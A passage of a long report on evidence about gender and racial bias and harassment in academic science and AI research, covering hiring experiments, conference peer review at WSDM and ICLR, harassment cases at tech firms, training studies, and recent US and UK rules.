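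Psychologists disagree about how well scores on the Implicit Association Test predict behaviour. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of about 0.27 between scores and behaviour or judgements, which means that scores account for about 7 percent of the variation. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) found a correlation of about 0.15 for tests on race, or about 2 percent of the variation. Small effects do add up over many decisions, as defenders of the test point out. But the same person can get quite different scores on different days, so the test is a poor way to identify biased individuals.

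It is also unclear whether implicit associations cause the behaviour. In *A meta-analysis of procedures to change implicit measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) combined nearly 500 studies and found that changing people's scores on these measures did not reliably change their behaviour.

Few studies in this literature examine decisions with real consequences, and the most relevant one that does comes from France. In *Committees with implicit biases promote fewer women when they do not believe gender bias exists*, Régner, Thinus-Blanc and colleagues (2019) gave the IAT to members of 40 committees that chose scientists for senior research posts. They also asked members whether discrimination and other outside barriers held women back. In the second year of the study, committees with stronger associations between men and science promoted fewer women, but only if their members tended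 to doubt that such barriers existed. However, 40 committees is a small sample for a result that depends on two attitudes at once, and those attitudes were not randomly assigned, so committees with different beliefs may have differed in other ways too.

### Hiring experiments that disagree

The best-known hiring experiment found a large bias against women. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012) asked 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics to assess a student's application for a job as a laboratory manager. The application had a man's name for 63 of the professors and a woman's name for 64. The professors believed the student would see their feedback.

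They rated the man's competence at about 4.1 on a seven-point scale and the woman's at 3.3. They offered him an average salary of $30,238 and her $26,508, or 12 percent less. They were also less willing to mentor her. The gaps ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.7, the average rating under a man's name is higher than about three quarters of the ratings under a woman's.

Female professors showed the same bias as male ones, and overall the professors liked the woman more than the man. Moss-Racusin and colleagues concluded that the bias was probably unintended. Professors who scored higher on the Modern Sexism Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to women, rated the woman lower, but their scores had no clear relation to their ratings of the man.

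A much larger replication, *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* by Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues, found the opposite. It reused the original materials in three experiments with professors across science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at US research universities. These professors favoured the woman, though by less than professors in the original study had favoured the man. More than 1,100 took part, according to *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring* (2025), a post on the blog Unsafe Science by a co-author of the replication.

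Chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the original gap in hireability was 0.75 and, with 127 professors, its margin of error is about 0.36 either way. Professors' attitudes may have changed since then, or the first group may have been unusual. Some professors may have recognised the materials, as the original experiment is famous. Whatever the reason, the replication is better evidence of how professors respond to such an application now.

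Earlier experiments on more senior posts had found an effect in the same direction. Williams and Ceci (2015), in *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women*, asked professors in biology, engineering, economics and psychology to choose between finalists for tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent post. Across five experiments with 873 participants, professors preferred a woman to an equally qualified man by about two to one.

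Critics questioned the design, and WISELI, a women-in-science institute at the University of Wisconsin, collects their responses in *Commentary & Media Coverage*. Anyone comparing a man and a woman side by side can guess what the experiment is about and may want to look fair. Williams and Ceci anticipated this and had 127 professors rate only one candidate each. They also gave 35 engineering professors full CVs instead of short descriptions. A more serious limitation is that their main candidates were outstanding, whereas the student in the 2012 experiment was promising but had a mixed record. Stereotypes can affect a judgement more when the evidence is ambiguous. A follow-up, *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* (Ceci and Williams, 2015), found that the preference for women did not extend to choices between a woman and a more accomplished man.

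Some recent European experiments also found a slight advantage for women. Solga, Rusconi and Hofmeister (2025), in *Gender biases in assistant professor recruitment*, asked 1,857 professors at German universities in 2020 to rate invented applicants. Women had a small advantage in every group of subjects, including mathematics and physics, where a research grant nevertheless improved a woman's ratings less than a man's. Kulic (2025), in *Gender bias in evaluating assistant professorship applicants?*, found an advantage for women in Germany but no difference between women and men in Italy.

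Real appointments in Italy look worse for women. Camilla Gaiaschi, a researcher at the University of Salento, used government recruitment data to compare men and women with equal characteristics and productivity. She found that women were less likely to move from a postdoctoral post to an assistant professorship (*Gender gap present from start of academic careers, study finds*, Times Higher Education). The two results can both be right, because professors may judge a stranger's CV fairly but prefer a candidate they already know, or the men and women in the data may differ in unrecorded ways.

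The Unsafe Science post lists seven experiments on academic hiring that found more bias against men and three that found more bias against women. It claims that the seven had over 20 times as many participants, 14,975 against 616. But the 14,975 includes 9,054 for a German experiment with 1,857 professors, so it apparently counts ratings instead of people. It also includes 1,818 from an earlier article on German professors by some of the same researchers, and many of these may be the same participants. Without the double counting, the total is closer to 5,900, or about ten times as many. Most of the experimental evidence still shows bias against men, but by a much smaller margin than the post suggests.

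One of the three exceptions, a 2020 study by Eaton and colleagues, may be more relevant to AI than its size suggests. They asked 251 biology and physics professors to assess identical candidates for a postdoctoral post. Physicists rated men as more competent and hireable, while biologists did not. The share of women in AI is closer to that in physics than in biology, but this is weak evidence that the same bias exists in AI.

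None of these experiments focused on people who hire AI researchers at universities or companies. Company managers may also respond to different pressures than professors do.

### What the 2023 review concluded

The economist Shulamit Kahn had documented inequalities between men and women in her field, while Ceci and Williams had argued that academic science mostly treated women fairly. They spent almost five years reviewing the evidence together. Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023), in *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, covered research from 2000 to 2020. Stewart-Williams (2026), in *What We Leave Out When We Talk About Sexism in Science*, an opinion essay, summarises their verdicts:

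| Area | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Tenure-track hiring | Bias in favour of women |
| Grant funding | Little evidence of bias against women |
| Journal acceptance | Little evidence of bias against women |
| Letters of recommendation | Little evidence of bias against women |
| Teaching evaluations | Some evidence of modest bias against women |
| Salaries | Some evidence of modest bias against women |

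Stewart-Williams also mentions the review's finding that between 2015 and 2020 other researchers cited the 2012 laboratory manager experiment about seven times as often as the one by Williams and Ceci. He attributes this to a preference for evidence of bias against women. The earlier paper's three-year head start can hardly explain a difference this large.

The most substantial objection is to what the reviewed studies held constant. Garr-Schultz and colleagues argue that academic science has "masculine defaults", practices that reward behaviour associated with men, such as self-promotion. Association for Psychological Science's *Has Academia Become More Gender-Fair for Women?* describes their proposals for removing these defaults or balancing them with other values. If the defaults help men publish more, a study that compares men and women with equal numbers of publications will miss this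 part of the disadvantage. The objection is sound for studies of real grants and salaries, but it doesn't apply to experiments with identical applications, which are meant to test only the final judgement.

As PsyPost noted, the review also leaves out everyone outside the tenure track, who make up a large part of the workforce. In AI, this group includes postdoctoral researchers and company staff.

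### Race in promotion decisions

Research on race shows a similar contrast between invented candidates and real ones. Wu and Dasgupta gave 796 tenured biology and chemistry professors the same CV under names that suggested different races and genders. Black and female candidates received higher ratings for their research than white and male candidates, and more recommendations for promotion, according to the abstract quoted in Stewart-Williams's *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*. Wu and Dasgupta collected the data in 2020 and 2021, soon after George Floyd's murder, and caution that the result may not hold after the US government turned against diversity measures in 2025.

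Masters-Waage, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2024) examined real promotion and tenure cases in *Underrepresented minority faculty in the USA face a double standard*. Inside Higher Ed reports that the data covered nearly 1,600 people at five universities, and that Black and Hispanic candidates received 7 percent more negative votes from members of college-wide committees than white and Asian candidates did. They were also 44 percent less likely to get a unanimous recommendation from those committees. Decisions by department committees, which come before the college-wide vote, and by provosts, which come after it, showed no such gap.

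The observational study may have missed differences between real candidates, and the professors in the experiment risked nothing by being generous. The location of the gap in the second study is still informative, because an average over all three levels would have hidden much of it, and college committees usually know a candidate's subject less well than the department does.

### The WSDM experiment

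The best experiment on peer review in computing took place at the 2017 conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM), fields that make heavy use of machine learning. The organisers randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which saw authors' names and affiliations. Almost every paper had two reviewers from each group. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) analysed the results for 500 papers.

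They used the double-blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether reviewers who knew who the authors were rated papers more positively than that estimate would predict. They report the results as odds multipliers, which the last column below converts to the chance of a positive review for a paper that would otherwise have a 25 percent chance.

| Feature of the paper | Odds multiplier | Chance of a positive review |
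| --- | --- | --- |
| Author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 41% |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 35% |
| Author at a top-50 university | 1.58 | 34% |
| At least one woman among the authors | 0.78 | 21% |

The effects of company, fame and university were statistically significant, but the effect of gender was not (p = 0.16). The margin of error for gender runs from a multiplier of about 0.55, a large penalty for women, to 1.11, a slight advantage. When Tomkins and colleagues combined their result with six other experiments, mostly outside computing, the penalty for women became significant. Being from the United States made no difference, and reviewers did not significantly favour authors from their own country.

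Seeing authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted. Single-blind reviewers volunteered to review 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for double-blind reviewers, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. The conference considered these preferences when assigning papers, so some of the enthusiasm for famous authors may have come from reviewers who already liked their work.

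The main weakness is in the statistics. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) showed that the method can report bias too often when the estimate of quality is inaccurate. If famous authors do write better papers, two blind reviewers will capture only part of that difference, and the analysis can attribute the rest to fame even if the reviewers who saw the authors' names were fair. This is a realistic concern at WSDM, where two blind reviewers' quality ratings of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. The effect of prestige is probably real, since experiments in other fields have found it too, but the multipliers may be too high. WSDM moved to double-blind review the year after the experiment.

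### Gender and prestige at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, is unusually easy to study because it publishes its rejected papers and all its reviews. *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021) used the conference's 2018 switch to double-blind review as a natural experiment. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) found that, across 5,027 papers, scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch. Other changes at the conference from year to year could also have affected scores, but the result fits what happened at WSDM.

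The evidence on gender is weaker. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) reported that women received lower scores and had a lower acceptance rate at ICLR 2020. The conference accepted 23.5 percent of papers with a woman as first author and 27.1 percent of those with a man. Women were about 11 percent of first authors, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. A companion paper, *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), reports a p-value of 0.085 for the difference in scores by first author's gender and no significant difference by last author's. Review was double-blind, so most reviewers should not have known the authors' gender unless they had seen the paper elsewhere.

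Even if bias caused the whole gap in acceptance, it would explain little of women's low numbers. If women were first authors of 10.6 percent of submissions, those acceptance rates would reduce their share to 9.3 percent of accepted papers. As in robotics, most of the imbalance exists before review, but it has been shrinking. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) found that women's share of first authors among ICLR submissions rose from 11 percent in 2017 to 21 percent in 2024. However, they inferred gender from first names and could do so for only 42 percent of first authors, because the method fails for many non-Western names.

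The findings on prestige mostly concern area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. Tran and colleagues found that having an author at a top-ten university helped a paper as much as an extra 0.15 points on its average score. They wrote that the effect remained significant after they controlled for the last author's reputation, but the p-value they reported, 0.072, is just above the usual threshold. Most of the effect came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell. Papers from Google and DeepMind got no advantage, and papers from Microsoft did worse than their scores predicted, so area chairs were not simply favouring famous employers.

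Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were close to the acceptance threshold. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than the rest. While the anonymous version of a paper is under review, its authors may also post a preprint, a public version with their names on it. The gap in acceptance rates was 3.4 points when a preprint revealed the authors and 0.2 points when none did.

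Area chairs could still be responding to differences in quality that the scores didn't reflect. If they held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should later do better than other accepted papers with similar scores, and their rejected papers should do better than other rejected papers with similar scores. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the papers' citations, novelty and, for rejected papers, where they were eventually published. In 27 such comparisons, they found no reliable sign of a higher standard for authors from less prestigious institutions or from countries outside the rich, democratic West. The main comparisons on gender were inconclusive.

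This result doesn't show that the area chairs were unbiased. Someone who assumes that work from a famous university is better, and is right on average, would pass the test while still judging individual papers by where their authors work, which double-blind review is meant to prevent. The result also suggests that the rule works well when nobody can look up the authors.

Hiding names can't remove every clue to an author's background. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) describes work in which Lepp and Smith (2025) found that ICLR reviewers criticise writing more harshly when the authors come from countries where English is less widely spoken. Some of that criticism may be fair, but it still puts those authors at a disadvantage unrelated to their results.

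AI reviewers may have similar biases. In a 2025 experiment, *Prestige over merit*, a language model assessed identical manuscripts under different names and institutions. The paper reports that institutional prestige influenced the model's judgements, while the average effects of gender and race were 0.3 percent or less.

### From one decision to daily treatment

An average effect near zero is good evidence that a particular decision is not what keeps most women out, but individual evaluators may still be biased. If half of the professors in a group favour men and half favour women by the same amount, the average is zero, but a woman whose application reaches a professor who favours men is still at a disadvantage. The 2012 experiment found this kind of variation, since professors' attitudes predicted how they rated the woman.

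Small effects can also accumulate. If women had a 5 percent lower chance than men at each of five successive steps, their chance of getting through all five would be 23 percent lower, though a study of any one step might miss the difference. An advantage at one step can also offset a loss at another. In US hiring data from 1995 to 2003, quoted in the Unsafe Science post, women earned 45 percent of biology doctorates but made up only 26 percent of applicants for tenure-track jobs, and received 34 percent of the offers. The offers show no sign of bias against women, but data on offers can't be used to explain why so few women applied, so each step needs to be studied separately.

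The evaluators in these experiments also never had to work with the person they were judging, so the results don't show how they would treat a colleague who interrupts them in a meeting, asks for credit or complains about a supervisor. A department could prefer to hire a woman and then leave her out of conversations. One woman in a Swiss robotics lab said her colleagues left her out in this way. Many women in AI report microaggressions, but their reports are not evidence that hiring committees prefer men.

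## Why the conduct persists, and what rules and training have changed

Unlike a hiring experiment, which isolates one decision, harassment in a research group involves a series of decisions by the target, colleagues, managers and sometimes a later employer. The table compares the public cases, which went wrong at different points in that series. It includes allegations as well as findings, and Rubin and Jaeger deny the accusations against them.

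| Case | Power over the target | Who knew early | Who investigated | What became public | What followed | Could the next employer know? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lum's essay | Senior researchers who might review her papers | Women who warned each other | Google and a university, each looking into its own man | The allegations, not the conclusions | Both men left their posts | Yes, from the press |
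| Jaeger, Rochester | A professor in the department | Colleagues, and the university by 2016 | The university, then lawyers its trustees hired | A full report | He stayed and several complainants left | Yes |
| Rubin, Google | Co-founder of Android, where she worked | Google's chief executive | Google | Nothing for three years | A $90 million exit package | Not until late 2017 |
| Suleyman, DeepMind | Co-founder and head of a division | Staff, for years | A lawyer DeepMind hired | The complaints, after 18 months | Leave, fewer duties, then a post at Google | Google knew; others could from 2021 |
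| Researcher, DeepMind | A senior colleague | DeepMind, by September 2019 | DeepMind | Her account, without his name | Dismissal without severance | Only from DeepMind, him or rumour |
| Gebru and Mitchell, Google | Executives above them | Managers they had complained to | Google | An apology and new policies | Both women lost their jobs | Yes, from the press |
| Alan Turing Institute | Leaders deciding on redundancies | The board, in 2024 | An unnamed third party, then the Charity Commission | The Commission's advice | Advice to trustees; the chief executive resigned | Yes, in outline |

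All of these cases are public because someone went to the press, a court or a regulator, or published an account. Complaints that an employer handled quickly and well rarely become public, so the table can show how cases go wrong but not how often they do.

### What the cases have in common

Dependence on a few senior people explains Lum's fear of her future reviewers and the fears of students whose advisers opposed the NeurIPS name change. It explains less of what happened at Rochester, where several of the complainants were professors, or at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led a team and were well known outside the company. Their standing got them a hearing, but they still ended up working elsewhere.

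The students Lum knew, and Google staff before the walkout, warned each other privately instead of reporting misconduct. But the woman who accused Rubin, the DeepMind employee known as Julia and the staff at the Turing Institute all complained formally. People probably still rely on private warnings partly because they see how little formal complaints achieve.

In every case, the employer or someone it chose carried out the first investigation. The one at Rochester cleared the accused, but Google believed the women who accused Rubin and Singhal, and DeepMind dismissed its researcher. At the two companies, the conflict of interest is easier to see in the exit packages, the silence and the delays than in the findings. At the 2025 workshop on harassment in academia, the organisers asked a panel what single thing they would change. Ana Vidu, a researcher in Spain, chose leadership that deals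 with harassment instead of protecting the institution's reputation, the InterAcademy Partnership reports. She added that strong leaders can sometimes make up for weak policies.

Confidentiality mattered most when people changed jobs. It let Rubin raise money and Singhal join Uber before outsiders knew why they had left Google. It does not explain what happened to Suleyman after 2021 or to Jaeger, because their cases were public. Disclosure lets the next employer take the conduct into account, but does not determine what that employer will do.

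### Why people do not report

Most targets never make a formal complaint. In *Sexual harassment in academe is underreported*, Aguilar and Baek (2020) examined how this varies across universities, using 2,343 accounts from an anonymous online survey that Karen Kelsky, an academic careers consultant, started in November 2017. About 70 percent of the respondents were students or postdoctoral researchers at the time of the incident.

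When each discipline is weighted by its size, about 37 percent said they had not reported the conduct. About 8 percent said their institution took action, and about 6 percent said it retaliated. Most of the rest described no response, though some of them may never have reported anything. Aguilar and Baek's own average for retaliation is 8 percent, but it gives 24 university staff the same weight as 925 people in the humanities.

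In the life and physical sciences, a category that included computer science, 47 percent had not reported, compared with 35 percent in the humanities. Half of the engineers had not reported, but there were only 32 of them. Students' odds of not reporting were about one and a half times those of faculty and staff, after adjustment for other characteristics. The odds were higher by a similar amount when the accused was a faculty member.

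The answers also show how people can be left with nowhere to report. One respondent gave up on a complaint after being "warned that it would get ugly". Another answered the question about the institution's response with "not applicable as happened at conferences". Heller described the same gap at statistics conferences.

Kelsky's respondents were volunteers who found the survey through social media, and some described what had happened to someone else. The survey did not record dates systematically, so incidents that happened under old rules are mixed with recent ones. The percentages are poor estimates for universities as a whole, but the difference between students and faculty is consistent with other research on power.

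Some rules meant to help may also discourage people from talking. Many US universities require employees to pass on what a student tells them about a sexual assault, even if the student wants it kept private. Aguilar and Baek cite a study in which 36 percent of students were unsure whether they would tell a faculty member. The robotics society's CARES committee, by contrast, forbids its members to pass anything on without permission.

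Others do not know that a procedure exists. In *Changing the narrative* (2026), a study of women in science and engineering in sub-Saharan Africa, 45 percent of the women knew of a harassment policy at the institution where they did their doctorate, and 54 percent knew how to report harassment. Only about 9 percent thought harassment by faculty was common in their programme. But in several discussion groups, women described advances by lecturers without calling them harassment, so the 9 percent figure probably understates how common it was.

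The employer makes a difference too. *Sexual harassment at work* (2026) draws on interviews with people who had been harassed. Most had worked in several organisations, and few had been harassed in all of them. They valued leaders who said clearly, before anything had happened, that harassment was unacceptable and would have consequences. Their view fits the wider evidence on organisational climate, although people who have had good experiences may give their leaders too much credit.

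### Training and complaint procedures in 805 companies

Employers mostly respond to harassment with training and formal grievance procedures. The most useful evidence on whether these work comes from *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019), a sociological study of 805 private US employers from 1971 to 2002.

By 1997, 95 percent of American companies had a grievance procedure and 75 percent had mandatory training, according to Dobbin and Kalev (2020). In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that companies could use such measures to defend themselves against hostile-environment claims, which gave companies a legal reason to keep the measures whether or not harassment fell. Surveys of federal workers suggest that it didn't. In 1980, when training was almost unknown, 42 percent of women reported at least one of six kinds of harassment in the previous two years.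 The figure was still 42 percent in 1987, when three quarters of staff had been through training, and it was 44 percent in 1994.

Rates of harassment are hard to compare over time because training can teach people to recognise and report more of it. Dobbin and Kalev therefore measured the share of women among managers, which should rise after a programme that reduces harassment, because harassment makes women quit. They asked each company when it had introduced its programmes and matched the answers with the annual workforce figures that companies must give the government. They then compared each company with itself over time, adjusting for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

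| Programme | White women | Black women | Hispanic women | Asian-American women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grievance procedure | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Fewer |
| Training for managers | More | More | No clear change | More |
| Training for all employees | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

These averages cover workplaces with very different results. Where women held few management posts, the share of managers who were Black, Hispanic or Asian-American women fell after companies introduced grievance procedures. For Black and Hispanic women, the falls disappeared once women held more than about 7 percent of the posts. Training for managers helped white women most where few managers were women, raising their share by an estimated 16 percent. It raised the shares of the other three groups, by 14 to 16 percent, only where women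 already held more than 37.5 percent of management posts. These are relative changes, so a 16 percent increase would take white women from 5 in 100 managers to 5.8.

Dobbin and Kalev attribute the contrast between manager and employee training to how each treats its trainees. Managers are treated as allies of the target and learn to spot trouble and step in, while employees are treated as possible offenders and hear a list of forbidden acts. In laboratory studies, men who scored high on a measure of willingness to harass often scored even higher after the employee type of training.

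Dobbin and Kalev think grievance procedures backfire because complaining often makes things worse. In one survey of federal workers, 66 percent of those who complained faced retaliation. Other studies found that women who filed complaints later had worse careers and health than women who kept quiet, though the women who complained may have suffered more serious harassment. Dobbin and Kalev found no sign that training improved the effects of grievance procedures.

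They suggest that white women lost ground in companies with many women managers because men there felt their dominance was threatened and resisted. This is the weakest part of the account, because the study did not measure what men felt, and a theory that predicts opposite results for white women and for other women is hard to test with these data. The study also splits three programmes by four groups of women and four kinds of workplace, which gives 48 estimates, and two or three of those would look significant by chance alone.

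The share of women managers is an indirect measure of harassment because it also depends on hiring and promotion. A company might also introduce a grievance procedure because women were already leaving. Dobbin and Kalev checked whether harassment training for managers worked only by signalling that the company favoured equality. If it had, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, but it didn't.

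The data end in 2002, before online training became common, and the study has no separate results for research labs. If heads of robotics labs count as managers, women's share of last authors, about 11 or 12 percent, would put the field among workplaces with few women in charge. In such workplaces, the study suggests that training managers helps white women, and that a grievance procedure alone may do harm, at least to Asian-American women. These findings are a reason to train lab heads to intervene, but applying them to robotics labs is a long extrapolation.

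The researchers recommend offering everyone bystander training, which teaches people to step in. The evidence for it comes mainly from students and soldiers who later reported that they had intervened or intended to. The researchers also point to online systems that store a report until someone else names the same person. Such a system could do openly what whisper networks do informally, but it would link reports from two women who met the same man at different conferences only if both used it.

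### Two US laws and a funder's rule

Two US laws of 2022 deal with contract terms that had kept cases out of public view. Under the *Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2021* (2022), an employer can't hold someone to an arbitration agreement that she signed before the alleged harassment, though she can still agree to arbitration afterwards. A court, not an arbitrator, decides whether the law applies. It covers only claims that arose on or after the day President Biden signed it, as the law firm Carlton Fields explains in *Sexual Harassment Claims, Individual and Classwide, Can No Longer Be Forced*. The law doesn't cover complaints of bullying without a sexual harassment claim, like those against Suleyman.

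The US Congress's *Speak Out Act* (2022) bars courts from enforcing a promise to keep quiet about sexual harassment or assault if the person made it before the dispute began. This matters because many technology workers sign a broad non-disclosure agreement on their first day. In a 2021 study cited in the CHRO Association's *Congress Passes Law Limiting NDAs*, more than half of the workers at the firms surveyed had one. It is unclear whether a dispute begins with the first incident or with the complaint, so the courts will have to decide.

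The bigger gap is that the law still lets someone who accepts money to settle a claim promise silence in return, as the National Law Review's *New Speak Out Act Voids Predispute Nondisclosure and Nondisparagement Provisions* points out. Both laws also free the complainant to speak without requiring the employer to disclose anything, so neither would have made Google explain why Rubin left.

Some funders require universities to report harassment. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the university research in computing and robotics in the United States. In 2018 it introduced a reporting rule that, as Aguilar and Baek note, lets it track harassment by the people it funds. A university must tell the NSF when it finds that the leader of a grant has harassed someone, or when it puts the leader on leave or restricts their work because of a harassment complaint. The NSF can then ask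 for a new leader, or suspend or end the grant.

The NSF rule reaches further than the two laws because it doesn't depend on the target speaking out. But it covers only people who lead grants, so a university need not report a postdoctoral researcher who harasses a student. A company lab without NSF money doesn't have to report anyone. Someone who resigns before the university acts may also escape the rule, and the NSF does not pass what it learns to the next employer.

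### The British duty to prevent harassment

British law has moved from compensating people after harassment towards requiring employers to prevent it. Since October 2024 employers have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of their staff. On 30 October 2026 the requirement became "all reasonable steps", according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026).

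The extra word means an employer can no longer pick some sensible measures and skip others. *Sexual harassment*, guidance by Acas, the public body that advises on disputes at work, gives the example of a firm that trains only the department where an incident happened and leaves a culture of crude "banter" elsewhere. Such a firm would very probably fail the test. A firm with out-of-date training might also fail, according to *Sexual harassment and harassment at work* (2026), by the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers.

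Employers have also become liable when outsiders harass their staff, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The rule covers sexual harassment and harassment linked to race, disability and other protected characteristics. An outsider can be anyone the worker deals with through work, according to Acas' *Third party harassment*. If a professor harassed a Google DeepMind researcher at a conference in London, the company might now be liable for failing to protect her. If a DeepMind employee harassed a student there, the rule wouldn't help her, because she doesn't work for the company.

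Enforcement is the weak point of employers' duty to prevent sexual harassment. Nobody can go to a tribunal just because an employer neglected the duty, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *FAQs the duty to prevent sexual harassment in the workplace*. If a worker wins a harassment claim, the tribunal can raise the compensation by up to 25 percent for the employer's breach of the duty, according to DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act*. The equality regulator can act without a claim, but it told Parliament it had received no extra money to do so, according to the CIPD. The UK Government does not expect to define "reasonable steps" in regulations until 2027 or 2028, according to its *Preventing workplace sexual harassment enabling regulations about reasonable steps*.

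Students in England have separate protection. Since 1 August 2025, universities there have had to follow a condition on harassment set by their regulator, the Office for Students (*Developing our approach to harassment and sexual misconduct*). They must publish how they prevent harassment and how to report it, and train staff and students (*New OfS condition to address harassment and sexual misconduct*). Any non-disclosure agreement a university makes with staff, students or visiting speakers about misconduct, including bullying, is void, according to the law firm Birketts' *The new law of higher education*.

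Companies do not yet face the same ban. Parliament has approved limits on such agreements for employers in general, but in July 2026 the CIPD still described them as pending. At that point, an engineer at a London AI company could still sign away her right to talk about a complaint against her supervisor, which a doctoral student at Oxford could no longer do.

The rules treat people without an ordinary job very differently:

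| Rule | Students | Contractors | Conference guests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US laws of 2022 | Only if they signed such a clause, for example as interns | Only if they signed such a clause | Only if they signed such a clause |
| NSF reporting | Only if the harasser leads a grant | Only if the harasser leads a grant | Only if the harasser leads a grant and his university acts |
| UK duty to prevent harassment | Only if they are also employees | Unclear for agency and self-employed workers, according to the CIPD | Only through their own employer |
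| Rules for English universities | Yes | Not named in the ban on secrecy agreements | Visiting speakers, for secrecy agreements only |

A doctoral student at a conference is therefore in the weakest position under most of these rules, and has to rely mainly on her university and the organisers' code of conduct.

### The US retreat from guidance and DEI programmes

While Britain was adding duties, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted two to one on 22 January 2026 to rescind the workplace harassment guidance it had issued in 2024. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said that the decision "does not give employers license to engage in unlawful harassment" and that the law was unchanged (EEOC, 2026).

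Lucas had mainly objected to what the guidance said about gender identity. But the nearly 200-page document also covered harassment over race, age, disability and religion, according to the ABA Journal's *After EEOC rescinds anti-harassment guidance, what comes next?*. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* reports that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against rescinding it, pointed out that it also dealt with newer problems such as online harassment. Lucas is right that targets keep the same legal rights, but employers and staff have lost an official explanation, with examples, of how the commission understood those rights.

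In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to close their DEI programmes and to require contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no DEI programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. The same month, Meta told its staff that it was ending its main DEI programmes, including a practice of considering candidates from varied backgrounds for each job. In February Google told employees that it would stop setting hiring goals for underrepresented groups, and mentioned its obligations as a federal contractor. Google was then just over four years into the $310 million commitment from its shareholder settlement.

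Universities and funders also cut diversity programs. The University of Michigan, which has its own robotics department, closed its central DEI office in March 2025. Starting in April, the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them for projects to bring more women and minorities into science. A court later ordered it to restore some of the grants at the University of California.

Critics of DEI programmes argue that a manager with a hiring goal may choose people by sex or race, which US law forbids whichever group benefits. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of a majority group who claim discrimination need no stronger evidence than anyone else. Critics also argue that the goals correct a bias that no longer exists, and they can cite the experiments in which professors slightly preferred women. They also worry that special treatment casts doubt on the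 people it is meant to help, as one woman in the Swiss robotics labs felt.

These arguments carry weight against preferences in selection, but little against free childcare at a conference, a confidential adviser or an outside investigator, since none of these requires choosing a candidate by sex or race. The term "DEI programme" covers both selection preferences and these other measures, so an employer that drops all its DEI programmes may lose some that few critics object to.

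Critics also say that the programmes don't work, and they have a good case when it comes to training. In a 2019 field experiment with about 3,000 employees at a global company, Edward Chang and colleagues gave some of them a short online diversity course. The course improved attitudes among groups that had been less supportive of women, but did not change their behaviour.

In 2006 Dobbin, Kalev and their colleague Erin Kelly compared programmes at private US employers and found that diversity training did the least to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Mentoring had modest effects, and making a particular person or committee responsible for progress had the broadest effects. That study was also observational, and companies that appoint someone to be responsible may already care more about diversity. Still, it supports Gebru's call to hold leaders accountable for results.

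## Who leaves, and at which career stage

Women may never enter AI, or they may leave during training or as senior researchers. A remedy for one of these problems does little for the others, so anyone responsible for improving diversity needs to know where the shortage begins. No one seems to have followed a large group of AI researchers through their careers, so the best evidence on departures comes from computer science or from universities as a whole.

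### Who works in AI

Recent estimates of women's share of the AI workforce run from about a quarter to a third, depending on whom they count. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors outside China by their research, datasets and models. WomenTech Network's *200+ sourced findings, US and global* collects figures from LinkedIn. *Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* covers professors, using US university staff lists and inferring gender from names.

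| Group | Women's share | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI professionals, US, 2025 | 34.3% | LinkedIn |
| AI professionals, worldwide, 2024 | 30.5% | LinkedIn |
| AI authors and inventors, US, 2025 | 27.7% | Zeki |
| AI authors and inventors, UK, 2025 | 27.4% | Zeki |
| New hires into AI roles, US, 2025 | 26% | LinkedIn |
| Computer science professors, US, 2020 | 17.1% | University staff lists |

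Women's share of authors and inventors ranges from 17.5 percent in Japan to 32.3 percent in Saudi Arabia, and in almost every country it has barely changed since 2010. The AI figures in the table are all higher than the 22 percent used in the affinity groups' survey, and much higher than the 12 percent in an older count of AI paper authors. Much of the difference is probably due to definitions, since the people LinkedIn counts as AI professionals presumably include many who apply AI without researching it.

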